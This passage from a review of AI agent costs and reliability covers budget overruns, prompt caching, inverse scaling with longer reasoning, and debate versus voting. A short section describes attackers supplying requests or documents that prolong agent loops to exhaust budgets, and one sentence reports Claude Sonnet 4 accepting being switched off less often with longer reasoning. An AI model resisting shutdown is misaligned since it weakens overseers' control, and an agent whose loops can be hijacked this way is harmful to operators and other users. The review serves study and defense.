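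The catalogue shows that overruns recur in software from many independent developers. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan selected reports that contained an overrun, and there is no count of the runs that went well. As a partial check, Khan also took 20 popular agent projects without filtering them for budget problems and found relevant reports in 12. Only one person classified the reports, often from just a title and a first comment. The check makes it less likely that the original search terms created the pattern, but it doesn't show that 60 per cent of projects overspend.

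### Several agents, one budget

A budget that looks correct can also fail when several agents spend from it at once. Khan demonstrates this with three sub-agents that share a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a US cent). Each sub-agent checks whether enough money is left, then makes one model call that costs 23 units.

The three sub-agents run in parallel, and the program records a call's cost only after the call returns. All three check the budget while it still shows nothing spent, then go ahead and together spend 69 units. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which operation happens first. The check would work if the sub-agents ran one after another. In parallel, they exceeded the budget in all 30 trials.

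The fix is to reserve the money before each call, checking the budget and making the reservation in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Khan's corrected version reserved 31 units per call because the exact cost is unknown in advance. After the first reservation only 29 units remained, so the program refused the other two calls and spent 23 units in total. It stayed within budget in all 30 trials, but it refused a second call that would have fit, since two calls would have cost 46 units.

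Splitting the budget in advance also prevents the race. With 60 units, each sub-agent gets 20, less than the reservation of 31, so none of them can start. With 100 units, each gets 33, and all three finish.

The trials used settings that make the model's output nearly identical each time, so the thirty trials are not independent evidence. They demonstrate a mechanism in code that Khan wrote for the purpose. The overrun follows from simple arithmetic and grows with the number of sub-agents. Twenty sub-agents that all checked the budget at the same moment would use 460 units against the same limit of 60. The damage is still smaller than in a loop with no limit, because once the calls in progress have returned and the program has recorded their usage, the next check will refuse any more.

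Limits on steps don't keep spending within a budget either. In another of Khan's tests, frameworks that limited only the number of steps spent up to roughly fourteen times a small dollar cap, because limiting the number of calls doesn't limit the length of each one.

### Why later turns cost more

Providers usually charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so many agent programs resend the whole history on every turn. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the resulting formula. If each turn adds t tokens, the input on turn k is about kt tokens, and the total over n turns is

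t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2.

Because each turn resends the earlier text, the total number of input tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 20 turns process 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 input tokens, compared with 40,000 if the program could send each piece of text only once. At 100 turns, the totals are 10.1 million and 200,000. With resending, five times as many turns therefore process about 24 times as many input tokens.

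A program can slow this growth by condensing or dropping old messages. If it holds every call to at most W tokens, n turns use at most nW tokens, so the total grows only in proportion to the number of turns. But this limits the size of each call, not the number of calls. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that a threshold for triggering compression does not bound total token consumption. A loop with no other limit will keep running and use up to W tokens on each turn.

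### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching makes resending much cheaper. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its work on that text and charge less for those tokens. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on many models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price for a standard write on its newer models, and a tenth or a twentieth for reads.

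The table applies these rates to the example. It gives each cost as the equivalent number of normally priced input tokens and assumes that the cache never fails.

| Method | 20 turns | 100 turns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece of text sent once | 40,000 | 200,000 | 5 times |
| Whole history resent, no cache | 420,000 | 10,100,000 | 24 times |
| Resent, cached reads at a tenth | 88,000 | 1,240,000 | 14 times |
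| Resent, cached reads at a fortieth | 59,500 | 497,500 | 8 times |

On Claude Fable 5.2, where normal input costs $8 per million tokens, caching cuts the input cost of the 100-turn run from $80.80 to $3.98. The cost still grows faster than the number of turns, because the model rereads the whole preceding context on every turn. Rereading becomes a larger cost than writing to the cache after 26 turns if cache reads are priced at a tenth of normal input, and after 101 turns if they are priced at a fortieth.

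Caching also doesn't stop a loop. Suppose a program gets stuck like the Bisheng function and resends an unchanged history of 200,000 tokens every ten seconds. On Fable 5.2, with every token in the cache, each pass costs 4 cents, which adds up to about $350 a day before any charge for output.

The savings from caching depend on how often the loop runs. Anthropic's standard cache entry expires five minutes after its last use, so a loop that waits ten minutes between attempts would pay the cache-writing price for the whole history every time. In the 20-turn example, that would cost the equivalent of 525,000 tokens, more than without caching. Condensing the history can also cause a cache miss, because the new request no longer begins with the same text, and it can remove information the agent needs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 per cent of the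 tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8 per cent, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured savings of 41 to 80 per cent from caching across four models that answered research questions by searching the web. But their agents started with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, and caching only those instructions saved about as much as caching everything. The experiment therefore confirms the discount but provides little evidence about how much caching saves on long, growing histories.

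In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analysed 600 published runs of programming agents, most of them dozens of turns long. They simulated an almost perfect cache, which would have served 98.6 per cent of the input tokens. Ignoring this cache made the runs look about seven times as expensive as they would be with it. With a cache that worked only half as well, the factor fell to 1.45, so the factor of seven is close to the best case for caching.

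Even with the cache, doubling the number of turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. The number of turns explained 84 per cent of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average length of tool results explained 4 per cent. Part of the relationship between turns and cost is unavoidable, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. The published collection also excludes runs that reached their iteration limit, which would have shown what a stuck agent costs.

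In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. All eight models solved the same 230 tasks, and none solved another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed to solve, by under half a million per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files much more often.

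The models were also poor at predicting their own consumption. When Bai and colleagues asked them for estimates before they started, the estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. An operator therefore can't rely on the agent to predict when a task will have high consumption.

### When somebody else prolongs the loop

The loops described so far ran on by accident. But if a model's output, a tool's result or an error determines whether a loop continues, anyone who can influence these can influence how long it runs. In Hou and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can only supply the kind of material the agent already reads, such as a request, a document or a web page, and cannot change the program or its settings.

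This makes an unbounded loop a denial-of-service risk: an outsider could use it to make a service unavailable. The attacker sends one request, and the operator pays for every model call that follows. Even if the operator can afford the bill, the stuck run occupies computing capacity and uses up the calls that a provider allows per minute, so other users have to wait. If the loop includes an action such as opening a support ticket, the system will repeat that too. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of their 68 failures could exhaust a budget and that the same number could tie up a model service.

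*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes attacks that increase an agent's token consumption without necessarily preventing it from finishing its work. An operator who monitors only whether tasks succeed may miss them. The paper proposes that the software hosting the agent should control its budget and check its progress independently, so that the agent can plan freely but can't raise its own budget. This would also help limit accidental overspending, since models predict their own costs badly.

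There is less evidence of deliberate attacks than of accidental overruns. Khan's incidents were accidents, and Hou and colleagues identified weaknesses in code but did not report that anyone had exploited them. Operators still have good reason to set a limit that covers the whole loop, because it caps the loss whether the cause is a bug or an attacker.

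## When does longer reasoning make a single model less accurate?

Even with a cap on what a run can cost, a developer still has to decide how much reasoning to allow. The effect of length is easiest to study in a single model, because no other agent affects the result. Reasoning models, which companies train to write out intermediate steps before answering, generally solve harder problems when they write more. Researchers call the computation a model uses while answering test-time compute, and they call it inverse scaling when accuracy falls as that compute rises.

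Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed or chose tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to reduce accuracy. Their results therefore show that accuracy can decline, but not how common this is. They tested nine models, all since superseded: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

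The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. For imposed length, they gave the model a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt and told it to use the whole budget, except with the OpenAI models, where they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. For natural length, they asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank across all the questions.

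### Questions whose answer is always two

The first tasks are 5,000 counting questions. Each names two objects, such as an apple and an orange, then gives one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many objects there are, so the answer is always 2. The distractors are irrelevant statements full of numbers in half the questions and snippets of Python code in the other half.

One question mentions a board game and a video game and asks for the total number of games. It also gives a 13 per cent probability that they are imported, a 61 per cent probability about who gave them, and a friend's opinions that the total is very unlikely to exceed 38 and very likely to be even. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4 answered 2 after a short explanation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it twice reached the answer of two games, but each time it returned to the percentages, which seemed too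 precise to be meaningless. It then looked for an even number below 38, multiplied 13 by 2, and answered 26.

As imposed length increased, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 85–90 per cent on the questions with numerical distractors, and to about 80 per cent on those with code. DeepSeek R1 showed no such decline at imposed length, but at natural length its accuracy on questions with five numerical distractors fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect on the numerical distractors, and its accuracy on the questions with code rose as imposed length increased.

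Gema and colleagues attribute the declines to the models attending to irrelevant details. In the traces they read, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and longer reasoning gave them more opportunities to do so. The size of the decline depended on the kind of distractor, and accuracy fell by no more than about two percentage points when the researchers instead used remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment.

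A second explanation is that models overfit to familiar framings, treating a question as a well-known problem because it looks like one. To test this, the researchers wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One mentions a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often named the paradox and then tried to solve it, and their accuracy fell as they were made to reason for longer. o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, presumably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

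Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which also contains irrelevant details. But the tests covered only three models, and the answers used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens. The result therefore applies only to the lengths models use for ordinary arithmetic, and doesn't show what would happen if a model spent 10,000 tokens on such a question.

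### Guessing a student's grade

In another task, the models predicted a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from a record of the student's daily study, sleep, exercise, social life and stress. Hours of study are by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grade.

One student studied for 6.2 hours a day and exercised for nine. The true grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without extended reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. Its longest reasoning included the plausible claim, unsupported by the data, that so much exercise and so little sleep would inevitably ruin the student's results. Across all 500 students, longer reasoning weakened the link between Opus 4's predictions and hours of study, and strengthened the link with sleep and stress. The predictions thus shifted from a sensible assumption towards a spurious correlation, a relationship that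 seems meaningful but doesn't help to predict the outcome.

A few worked examples largely corrected this. When the prompt included the records and grades of eight or sixteen other students, every model's predictions improved, and longer reasoning no longer made them worse for any model except o3-mini. The reasoning traces suggest that a model with examples could look for the most similar student and start from that student's grade, which made guesses about the effect of sleep less necessary.

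The examples have to fit the case, though. In a variant, the researchers divided the students into groups within which more study went with lower grades, even though it went with higher grades overall. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the same group as the student being predicted, but 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group, and more reasoning didn't reduce the larger error.

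### Logic puzzles and the overall pattern

The last main task uses 200 zebra puzzles, each with five to eight people in a row. A list of clues determines which person has which hobby, sport or favourite flower. The researchers estimate that a model that never backtracks needs at most about 6,400 tokens, well within the limits.

At natural length, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. At imposed length, the paper's summary table shows no clear overall decline for any model and an improvement for four (the three Claude models and o3-mini). The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek R1 at imposed length. The main text reports a sharp decline in accuracy, but an appendix describes the trend as flat or noisy.

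The table below shows how many of the nine models got worse, got better or showed no clear change as their reasoning grew longer. A change counts as clear only if it exceeds two percentage points (or 0.05 grade points of error) and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Task | Imposed length: worse / better / unclear | Natural length: worse / better / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 / 3 / 3 | 7 / 0 / 2 |
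| Counting, code distractors | 3 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 / 7 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 0 / 7 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 / 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 / 8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 / 4 / 5 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

When reasoning length is imposed, accuracy clearly declines in 11 of the 45 combinations of model and task and clearly improves in 11. At natural length, it clearly declines in 21 and clearly improves in none.

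Gema and colleagues also gave the models fifteen sets of questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety and measured the share of answers that fit a desired property. Most trends were flat or noisy. The clearest exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted being switched off in 60 per cent of its answers with little reasoning and 47 per cent with much more.

### Does the length cause the errors?

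The difference between the two columns matters because a natural run may be long because it went wrong. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in four runs out of five, using 6,000 tokens each time. In the fifth run it misreads a clue, reaches a contradiction, uses another 6,000 tokens looking for the mistake and gives a wrong answer. The extra tokens didn't cause the error, and stopping the model at 6,000 would not have produced the right answer. Ranking the five answers to each question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it can't remove this kind of reverse causation.

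Gema and colleagues favour a different explanation for the puzzle results. In the longest natural-length answers, they found that models tried one arrangement after another and questioned deductions that were already sound. They suggest that a set budget may keep a model more focused. Both explanations fit the traces. But four models improved on the same puzzles when the researchers set the length, so the natural-length results are weak evidence that length itself lowers accuracy on them.

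The evidence is stronger for the Claude models on the counting questions. The researchers chose each budget before the run began, so an early mistake can't explain a large budget. The prompt could still be partly responsible, because an order to use every token may suggest that a question is harder than it looks. In a third setup, the prompt told the models that they didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the numerical distractors, so the order can't be the whole explanation, although Opus 4 lost less accuracy than before on the code distractors.

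On more ordinary tasks, natural length makes less difference to accuracy. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. They split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were less consistent. The measure they used, error-incoherence, is

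variance / (bias² + variance),

where bias is the part of the error that recurs from run to run and variance the part that changes. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, and one whose wrong answers are scattered scores close to 1. Scattered errors are bad for anyone who relies on a single run, but taking several answers and combining them can reduce them.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable for identifying causes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225 per cent more tokens than correct ones. The study concluded that the models kept abandoning lines of reasoning too early, switching between them far more often when they failed, even though the extra tokens seem to show too much thinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself proposes a different cause, limited attention capacity.

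*CLASHarness* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, shows that comparing different models can give a misleading picture of how longer reasoning affects each one. Across ten models, those that wrote more reasoning passed fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.70. But when the researchers raised each model's reasoning effort from low to high, five improved significantly, four did not change and only one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got worse. Its pass rate fell from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent. It got caught in repetitive reasoning and reached the limit of 20 steps in 91.9 per cent of its failed rounds. Reducing the effort of all ten models because of the correlation would therefore have made half of them worse.

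### When a model reads its own mistakes

A long run can also go wrong because an early error stays in the model's input. If a model's chance of getting each step right were constant at p, and it never corrected itself, the number of steps it could complete with probability s would be about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it would have the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula behind these figures, which mainly assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, and then shows that accuracy falls as a task goes on.

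The task needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers call this self-conditioning: a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in its context. Since the researchers controlled the errors, harder questions can't explain the drop in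 accuracy. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to a wrong total, so the drop reflects new mistakes and not just old ones carried forward.

Longer reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their history was all right or all wrong. In their reasoning traces, they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers because the words and numbers needed to work out the total were still in the conversation. Once the software has discarded the documents, the council's writer would have nothing to check a wrong figure in the notes against.

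Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied an error that persists without causing new ones. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records in a row and numbered each one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting correctly from the wrong number. When the software supplied the true count before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

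Distractors and inherited errors can also combine. Irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in every run, and it rarely recovered. In a later experiment with the same kind of text, 15 of 20 runs contained a counting error without the reminder, and none did with it. The reminder worked in these tests because it came from a program that had the true count. Serval did not establish whether giving the reminder once would be enough, and the experiments cover one small model.

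### Distraction and overthinking in newer systems

Research from 2026 mostly uses other tasks and models, so it tests the general claim about long reasoning rather than the specific figures for Opus 4 or DeepSeek R1. The finding on distractors has held up, at least for models of the same generation. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages written for the question to eleven sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with the misleading passages. With distractors present, accuracy declined as reasoning grew longer.

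Lee and colleagues also gave reasoning models tools, including a search function and a calculator. The tools improved results on clean input but worsened them when the input contained distractors. The researchers suggest that the agents relied on whatever the tools returned, carried early guesses into later steps, and sometimes repeated a search because of irrelevant text, which brought in more of it. An agent that searches the web gathers its own distractors, so most benchmarks, which use clean prompts, probably overstate its accuracy.

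*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models follow stray instructions hidden in reference text. Turning on thinking lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but it did not affect all the models tested in the same way.

Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy on complex questions as well as easy ones. Models overthought easy questions in the counting tasks, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found the reverse on questions about what people believe about one another's beliefs. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks but reduced accuracy on the more complex questions. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both too much and too little reasoning in the same agent system. Over-reasoning used more tokens and tools without a proportional gain, while under-reasoning ended in wrong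 or incomplete answers.

More reasoning effort doesn't fix some failures. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5 per cent of cases at low effort and 65.8 per cent at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. The model seems to have lacked the information that doing nothing was acceptable, and longer reasoning couldn't supply it.

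Longer reasoning can also hurt performance by delaying a model's response. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark in which models play the video game League of Legends in real time, no model completed more tasks at high effort than at low effort. GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long to respond at high effort and completed a third fewer tasks. Delay is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, and with only 36 tasks, a few failures make a large difference.

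### Where longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning helps most clearly on tasks with many dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues also gave models a long list of words at once and measured how many of the corresponding numbers they could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without intermediate reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six. With it, DeepSeek R1 managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The results compare different models as well as different amounts of reasoning, but the increase from six steps to hundreds is too large to attribute to chance.

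Agents that use tools also benefit from more reasoning. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents work through five tasks in a row. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort increased the average number of tasks it completed from 3.40 to 5.00, and from 1.25 to 4.90 in a harder version. Its token use per solved task hardly changed, because at low effort it wasted more tokens on failed searches. Claude Sonnet 5 also completed more tasks at higher effort.

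The most detailed measurements on a recent model come from Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*. They ran Kimi-K3 on customer service, programming and general tool-use tasks, with reasoning off and at three levels of effort. Turning reasoning on at low effort slightly improved the success rate and saved 1.48 million tokens, because the agent wrote much less in its replies and tool calls. Going from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7 to 78.4 per cent. Going from high to maximum effort used another 0.80 million tokens, 81 per cent of them on tasks whose outcome stayed the same, and brought no measurable gain.

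Most of an agent's reasoning can still be useful after its performance plateaus. A model acting as judge classed 66 per cent of the reasoning at maximum effort as useful. To check such judgements, Zeng and colleagues intervened as the agent worked, deleting the passages that a judge marked as repetition or padding and having the agent choose its next action from what remained. On the programming tasks, removing 41 per cent of the reasoning left the success rate at 89.5 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the untouched runs. Removing all of it cut the rate to 73.0 per cent. On the general tool-use tasks, the rate was 65.0 per cent with nothing removed, 62.3 per cent with 46 per cent removed and 56.0 per cent with everything removed.

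These deletions are better evidence than a comparison of long and short runs, because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the effect. They also suggest that a simple cut-off is a poor way to save tokens. In most of the tests, the share of wasted reasoning was highest early in a run and lower towards the end, so stopping the agent part-way would often remove the more useful part.

A developer can find a model's plateau by running the same tasks at several settings, if the tasks have checkable answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating all extra computation as one budget, because extending one line of reasoning and generating several complete answers fail in different ways. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), additional computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable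 enough way to judge or combine them. Opus 4's candidates for the number of games included both 2 and 26, and the extra tokens gave it no better way to choose between them.

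## What does another round of revision or debate add?

Unlike longer reasoning within one model call, another round of revision or debate starts from existing answers, so it can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one. Accuracy rises only if the first happens more often than the second.

### A model with two rates

Suppose each round spoils a share s of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. If accuracy before the round is a, accuracy afterwards is

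a′ = (1 − s)a + r(1 − a).

Accuracy stops changing when the round spoils as many answers as it repairs, so that sa = r(1 − a). This happens at

a = r/(r + s).

If each round spoils 10 per cent of the right answers (s = 0.1) and repairs 20 per cent of the wrong ones (r = 0.2), accuracy approaches a limit of 0.67. A system that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 loses eight and repairs four in the first round, so its accuracy falls to 0.76. A system that starts with 50 right loses five and repairs ten, so its accuracy rises to 0.55. The first system gets worse, even though its wrong answers are twice as likely to change as its right ones, because it has four times as many right answers to lose. In both cases, each round closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap to the limit, so the early rounds change accuracy the most.

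Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula for a single model that revises its own answers. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy, and the predictions closely matched the actual results over five rounds on eight models and eight datasets. They call the limit an upper bound, but this is true only for a system that starts below it. When they gave Llama3-8B initial answers that were all correct, its accuracy fell to the same level it reached when they were all wrong.

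The formula assumes that the rates stay constant, but they may change when some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 40 per cent chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The first round repairs 20 per cent of the wrong answers, the second 15 per cent of those that remain, and the third about 11 per cent. Using the first-round rates would then overestimate how many answers later rounds repair. For Llama3-8B, the measured rates stayed nearly constant, perhaps partly because the model received only its latest answer each time and not the full history.

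Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, used the same model to predict the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five sets of mathematics problems, with an average error of 2.88 percentage points. This is weaker support than it seems if the rates came from the same runs they were used to predict. Over a long run, answers that keep switching must become right about as often as they become wrong, so r/(r + s) will be close to that run's average accuracy whatever the language model is doing.

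Their results for plain repeated revision are more informative. On 500 competition problems, a weaker model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) improved from 75.2 to 85.4 per cent with up to eight rounds and to 88.2 per cent with up to 64. QwQ-32B started at 94.2 per cent, reached 94.6 with eight rounds and ended at 93.8 with 64, changes that amount to only a few problems. As the formula predicts, a system gains a lot from revision when it is well below its limit and almost nothing when it is already near it.

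### Rates measured in debates

*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) reports the results of one round of debate among three models, all of which had received evidence designed to mislead them. Of the 232 teams that were initially right, 55 (24 per cent) switched to a wrong decision, while 11 of the 232 that were initially wrong (5 per cent) recovered. Accuracy fell from 50 to 41 per cent, and would approach 17 per cent if these rates stayed the same in later rounds. This was a stress test, so the rates are a poor guide to debates with honest evidence.

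Debate can also reduce accuracy without an attack. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models to judge other models' answers, traced the harm to panels whose judges disagreed. Three judges who were all right at first stayed right, but on split panels, a judge with the correct verdict gave it up in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. One panel built from a single model scored 87.04 per cent after debate, compared with 87.81 per cent for that model alone.

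Testing whether discussion itself does harm requires a control group that revises without it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared ten debating agents with ten that each corrected their own answers in isolation. The worst result was for Ministral-3-8B on hard arithmetic problems, where the debating team's accuracy fell from 27.7 to 18.3 per cent in one round and then recovered slightly to 20.7. Of all the problems, 33.3 per cent were solved only by isolated self-correction and 5.7 per cent only by debate. In 96 of the 100 problems that only self-correction solved, the debating team ended up wrong even though at least one of its agents had been right in the first round, and in 56 a majority had been right. A noise condition also lowered accuracy, though later, so this model may cope badly with any added text, not just with persuasive peers.

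Debate can change an answer without correcting it. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a panel and a single reference model each judged whether texts were supported by their sources. Where the two disagreed, the panel was right 54.3 per cent of the time on one dataset, 50.2 per cent on another and 29.6 per cent on a third. With a different reference model, several of the differences between panel and single model changed sign. A test of what debate adds therefore has to compare the panel with a single agent that uses the same model as the panel members.

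Some debates improve accuracy. In a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the gains came between the first and fourth rounds, and further rounds added little. Agreement among the agents levelled off at about the same time.

Groups finish quickly when a question is easy and everyone agrees, so longer debates contain the harder questions, and comparing them with short debates doesn't show what another round adds. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues recorded, the group was right 82 per cent of the time if it finished in one round and 46 per cent of the time if it needed more. This difference doesn't show that the longer debates would have been more accurate if they had stopped after one round.

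### Why debate may leave average belief unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a theory of why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent raises each answer's weight by one for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose there are five agents, each with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so that each believes the right answer with a strength of 0.6. On average, three of their five answers will be right. An agent's expected belief after the round is then

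(6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6,

the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

In a single debate, belief in the correct answer rises to 11/15 (0.73) if all five answers are right and falls to 6/15 (0.40) if all five are wrong. The agents' next answers depend on these updated beliefs, so chance results early on can sway the whole group. Averaged over many debates, though, these early shifts cancel out.

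The theorem requires that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is. This is true when all agents start with the same beliefs and see everyone's answers. More importantly, the theorem assumes that every answer counts equally, however good the argument for it. If right answers came with better arguments and agents gave those arguments more weight, their beliefs would drift towards the truth. The model excludes this by assumption, so the theorem doesn't show whether real language models respond to good arguments.

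There is some evidence that good arguments help agents reach the right answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used a model to rate the reasoning in debates about logic puzzles. Agents that followed highly rated reasoning, their own or a peer's, were right more than 90 per cent of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55 per cent of the time. This correlation does not show that better arguments caused the right answers, because easier puzzles may produce more of both.

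The same experiments show that an agent's chance of changing its answer depends on its peers. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97 per cent of the time, but an incorrect majority was much harder to correct. The two-rate formula with fixed rates therefore suits a model revising alone better than a debate. Suppose each agent simply copied a random member of a group with 80 right answers out of 100. On average, a round would change 16 right answers to wrong and 16 wrong answers to right. These changes would also cancel out at any other level of accuracy, so average accuracy would stay where it started instead of moving towards a limit.

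### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several agents by comparing five agents' majority vote before any debate with their vote after two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, which include arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
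|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Open debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Open debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Open debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate through a central agent, five rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

Voting without debate did best for both models, and longer open debates did worse than shorter ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains people attribute to debate.

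For Qwen, however, most of the difference comes from a single set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99 per cent and two rounds of open debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averages 73.2 per cent and debate 73.4. For Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic questions are excluded. Debate did slightly better on medical questions when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. It scored 84.2 per cent after two rounds and the vote scored 82.4, a difference of five answers out of 272. The results support the claim that debate rarely beats a vote, but not the claim that it usually does much worse.

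Voting works because independent errors seldom coincide. Suppose five agents each err 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A wrong majority requires at least three errors, and its probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 per cent. Five mediocre witnesses can thus be far more reliable than any one of them.

Shared errors remove most of this advantage. Suppose all five agents make the same mistake on 2 per cent of the questions, perhaps because they learned it from the same training data, and their other errors are independent. Each agent is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 2.03 per cent of the time, 17 times as often as when all errors were independent. Adding more agents would not bring this below 2 per cent.

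*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) expresses such overlap as an effective number of independent voters. With n agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In the example, ρ is about 0.39, so the five agents are worth about two independent ones.

Voting also makes errors more common when the most likely answer is wrong. If each of five agents independently gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the majority will give it 68 per cent of the time.

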